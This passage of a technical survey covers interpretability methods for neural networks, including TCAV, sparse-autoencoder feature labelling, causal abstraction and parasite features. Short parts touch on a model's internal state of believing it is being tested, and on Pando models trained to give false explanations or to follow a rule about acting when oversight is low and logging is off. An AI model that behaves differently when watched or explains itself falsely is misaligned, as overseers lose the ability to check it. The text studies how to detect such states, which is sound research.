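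A more complex probe can also learn to calculate a property itself, even if the model never calculated it. Researchers debated how complex a probe should be but never settled the question, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes the output into account. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an investigator:

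1. records a layer's activations for pictures of stripes and for random pictures;
2. trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and takes the direction that points from "random" towards "stripes" as the concept activation vector, v;
3. calculates, for each photograph of a zebra, whether moving the activations slightly along v would raise the "zebra" score;
4. reports the proportion of photographs for which it would.

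If F(h) is the "zebra" score for activations h, the result is:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with ∇F(h) · v > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

A high TCAV score is some evidence that the model's output depends on the concept, but the direction v can also include properties that usually accompany the concept. That could explain the high score for colour in the test by Goyal and colleagues where colour had no effect. The red bars were more often horizontal, so the direction for "red" may have partly represented "horizontal". The TCAV score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. It is 1 whether moving towards "stripes" raises every zebra score by 0.001 or by 0.5.

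### From where to what

Other methods start with parts of the model and then try to name them. An error by CLIP, a model trained on images and text, shows why this can help. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook (2024) observe in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that highlighting the paper label doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the apple. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

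Concept relevance propagation, developed by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, adds information about properties to heatmaps. It works like layer-wise relevance propagation, but keeps only the part of the output score that passes through one chosen channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places. Each channel gets its own heatmap, and people name the channel by looking at the image patches where it contributed most.

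Suppose 0.7 of a model's score for a red square passes through one channel and 0.3 through another. Both heatmaps cover the square, but the first channel's patches are all red and the second's all contain corners. "Mostly red, partly corners" is more informative than a single heatmap. But the names are still guesses. If the first channel's patches all show ripe tomatoes, it could respond to red, to round things or to both, and testing it on pictures of red boxes and green balls would help to tell which. Like Shapley scores, the two shares don't show whether the model needs both properties or only one.

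### Naming the features of a language model

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each direction d is a feature, and a is how active it is. For any one input, most of the a values are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing h from few active features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this training doesn't depend on whether people can understand the features, so someone has to name them afterwards.

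A language model usually writes the label for a feature. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, compared methods in which GPT-4o-mini is given 5 to 20 of the texts that most activate a feature and describes what they have in common. In their own method, the model must also choose how general the label is. The label can specify the exact word "color", any form of that word, or any word for a colour, such as "red" or "blue". These labels were about as accurate as ordinary descriptions and shorter, with a median length of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for the two older methods.

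Labels can be too specific or too general, like the causes in the debate about proportionality, and both errors are testable:

| Error | Example | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "Flowers", for a feature that responds only to roses | Write texts that fit the label and check whether they activate the feature |
| Too narrow | "Red roses", for a feature that responds to all roses | Collect texts that activate the feature and check whether the label fits them |

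Feature labels are often too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" got a high score. Suppose 100 texts contain "stop", and the feature activates only on the 20 that include one of those phrases. The label has 100% recall because it fits all 20 of those texts, but only 20% precision because it also fits the other 80. Comparing the 20 texts with random ones won't reveal the problem if few of the random texts contain "stop". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore includes a harder test, with texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being labelled.

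Some feature labels fail completely. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature with the public label "web development instructions". Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all, but texts about the programming language Dart did. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions of about half of the features were almost perfect, scoring at least 99.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The rest were too broad to varying degrees.

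A stricter test replaces the features with predictions based on their labels. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tried this on features from a similar method. Replacing even 20% of the features made the model worse because the labels were too imprecise. Adjusting the predictions to match how often each feature is normally active helped, but was still no better than removing that component of the model.

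### What a feature responds to and what it does

A label that perfectly predicts when a feature is active may still not describe how the feature affects the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes that researchers find features by observing the model but use them to intervene on it.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested a feature in a small Qwen model. The feature's label, "AI self-disclaimer", was based on the texts that activated it most. Without intervention, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced the share to 0%. At half that strength, the model began to sound like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. The result was clearer in a Gemma model,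 where pushing a similar feature in one direction replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we".

These interventions were large enough that the new behaviour may have little to do with what the feature does in ordinary use. At half strength, the intervention on the Qwen model added a vector about a third as long as a typical activation. Still, the interventions show that "AI self-disclaimer" doesn't fully describe the feature's effects.

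Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three features of the Qwen model. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three together filled some of these texts with placeholders instead of content. As with the model that answers "yes" to anything red or square, removing one cause at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. Suppressing all three features produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 cases, while random changes of about the same size did so in only 6 of 2,400, so the size of the change doesn't explain the result.

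### Attribution graphs and descriptions in English

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others as a model produced an output. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. As Šekrst and Geld recount, the graph showed a feature for "Texas" becoming active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An attribution that highlighted the word "Dallas" couldn't have shown that the model used the city's state rather than, for example, its size.

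Researchers name the features in such a graph the same way they name other features, and Boggust and colleagues note that researchers have needed skilled people to relabel them. The features also belong to a replacement model, which researchers train to imitate the original. Šekrst and Geld see this as a weakness, but one that the swap reduces, because the swap measures the effect on the original model's answer. They also object that each graph takes a lot of human work.

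Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, avoid much of that work. One copy of the model describes an activation in English, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

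Šekrst and Geld discuss an internal state that was described as the model's belief that it is being tested. Researchers had compared tests with ordinary conversations, steered the model towards and away from this state, and made prompts more realistic. Their measure of the state changed as expected each time. But Šekrst and Geld argue that a state that tracks artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would have changed in the same way. This is the same problem of coinciding properties, but inside the model. Realistic tests and artificial-looking requests from ordinary users would help to show which property the state tracks.

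### Copying a colour from one run to another

Causal abstraction offers a more exact way to test claims about internal variables. It compares a network with a simpler algorithm that the network might be carrying out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a paper that combines philosophy and computer science, use it to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. Roughly, each change to the network must have the same effect as the corresponding change to the algorithm:

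τ(Run(network after change i)) = Run(algorithm after change ω(i))

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates the changes.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal variable from one run to another. Suppose an investigator thinks that a certain variable in a model represents colour. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on a green square and record the variable's value.
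2. Run the model on a red square, but replace the variable's value with the recorded one.
3. Let the rest of the calculation continue and read the answer.

If the variable does represent colour, the calculation continues as though the image were a green square. Repeating the test with a red circle, again copying the colour from the green square, should make the model treat it as a green circle. The predictions for the four models are:

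| What the model responds to | Red square | Red square with copied green | Red circle | Red circle with copied green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | no | yes | no |
| Square | yes | yes | no | no |
| Red and square | yes | no | no | no |
| Red or square | yes | yes | yes | no |

Copying green changes both answers in the model that responds to red and neither answer in the model that responds to squares. It changes only the square's answer in the "both" model and only the circle's in the "either" model. The investigator should also copy the variable from a darker red square. If that changes an answer, the variable may track brightness.

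Recolouring the images would produce the same pattern of answers, but the interchange also shows where in the network colour has its effect. It can also distinguish the two versions of the "either" model that give the same answers to every image, one that always checks both properties and one that checks the shape only if it finds no red. An investigator can copy green into the run on the red square while holding the result of the shape check at its original value. The version that always checks both still answers "yes" because it had found a square, while the other answers "no" because it hadn't checked the shape.

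### Variables spread over many neurons

The variable to copy may be spread across several neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that checks whether two inputs are the same. One neuron calculates max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another max(0, x₂ − x₁). These values are equal only when the inputs are the same, so the pair of neurons represents sameness.

Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search, which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) summarises, deals with this by learning a rotation of the activations. An investigator rotates the activations from both runs, copies a few of the rotated coordinates from one run to the other, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The proportion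 of answers that match on test examples is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

In one experiment, a network saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find sets of neurons that represented these results, but they found both results after rotating the network's activations.

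Geiger and colleagues also adopt three conditions for an internal variable to represent a property. The variable must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the variable must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if red light on a white square gives a colour variable the value "red", and the model therefore answers "yes", the variable's incorrect value explains the incorrect answer. A successful probe supports only the first condition.

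### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map from network to algorithm to be linear. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be nonlinear, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, given a few assumptions. The most important is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Each layer must also have activations that could produce each possible output, and the network must be large enough for the algorithm.

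If every input has its own activations, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect look up the input, assign whatever value the algorithm requires, and choose activations that lead to the right output. An unrestricted map could therefore fit the "either" model to both accounts of how it checks colour and shape. Such a fit is uninformative, much like explaining any classifier's behaviour by the property of getting a "yes" from it.

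Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to name the recipient in a sentence where one of two people gives something to the other. With a non-linear map, a simple algorithm for the task fitted language models with random weights at 100% interchange intervention accuracy. These models had learned nothing, so the fit can't reveal how they solve the task.

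A linear map may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but an unrestricted map can find variables that explain nothing.

One reply is to allow only linear maps unless there is a good reason not to. In the experiments with names, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, which suggests that the maps were measuring something the model had learned. Some small networks do store information non-linearly, but Geiger and colleagues know of no study showing that a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable this way.

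Geiger and colleagues mainly reply that although an unrestricted map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, this needn't explain much. A good explanation should also help predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces because the child compares sameness in general, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

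Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. Their non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained only names that hadn't appeared in training. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable.

### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't solve the whole problem. The following year, some of the same researchers invented a false rule of English grammar, under which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are" (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, *Parasite Features*, 2026). No competent language model follows this rule, yet a linear map found a variable that appeared to control the verb in this way.

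The trick works by joining two unrelated directions. Suppose g represents gender and n determines the verb, with "are" when n is positive and "is" when it is negative. Gender has no effect on the verb. The map uses the sum u = g + n and the difference w = g − n, and the investigator copies only u:

| Run | g | n | u | w | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | is |
| "The woman" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | is |
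| "The man", with u copied from "the woman" | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | are |

Copying u changes the verb only because the map turned a difference in gender into a change in n. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that such features exist for linear maps whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output.

Sutter and colleagues found a more worrying case in arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and researchers had suggested that it might use a "carry" variable, much as people carry a one to the tens column when they add 27 and 64. A variable located with a linear map passed the interchange test. But removing the two directions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need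 the supposed variable, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The parasite features worked on examples that the researchers hadn't used to train the map, so predicting the results of swaps on more inputs of the same kind is not enough. *Position* (2026) recommends changing the inputs so that the proposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts don't.

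### Do named features predict new decisions?

According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations of models' internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help to predict decisions an investigator hasn't seen. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each rule used one to four of them. For example, a rule might be to approve an action only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

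An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and proposed a rule. A second AI used that rule to predict the model's other decisions. These are the averages for models that hadn't learned to explain themselves:

| Extra information | Correct predictions | Score for naming the right fields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based method | 79.7% | 78.4% |
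| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features with labels | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs | 73.3% | 60.2% |

Only the gradient-based methods reliably helped. The results were similar for models that had learned to give false explanations. When models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool.

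Zhong and colleagues also found that scores from the gradient-based methods were good at distinguishing the fields a rule used from those it ignored, while scores from sparse autoencoder features did no better than chance. The features could show that a model was representing a car's colour, but not whether the colour affected its decision.

This is evidence against relying on labelled features alone, but the test may have underestimated how useful they are. The autoencoders were trained before the models learned the rules, so they may have lacked features for the new decisions. The models were also small and the rules artificial. Unlike the Dallas example, the test did not involve swapping features between runs.

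The success of gradients on these inputs also doesn't show that heatmaps can tell properties apart. Each field had its own words, so a score for those words was already a score for one property. The pixels of a red square carry both its color and its shape, so a score for them doesn't show which one the model used.
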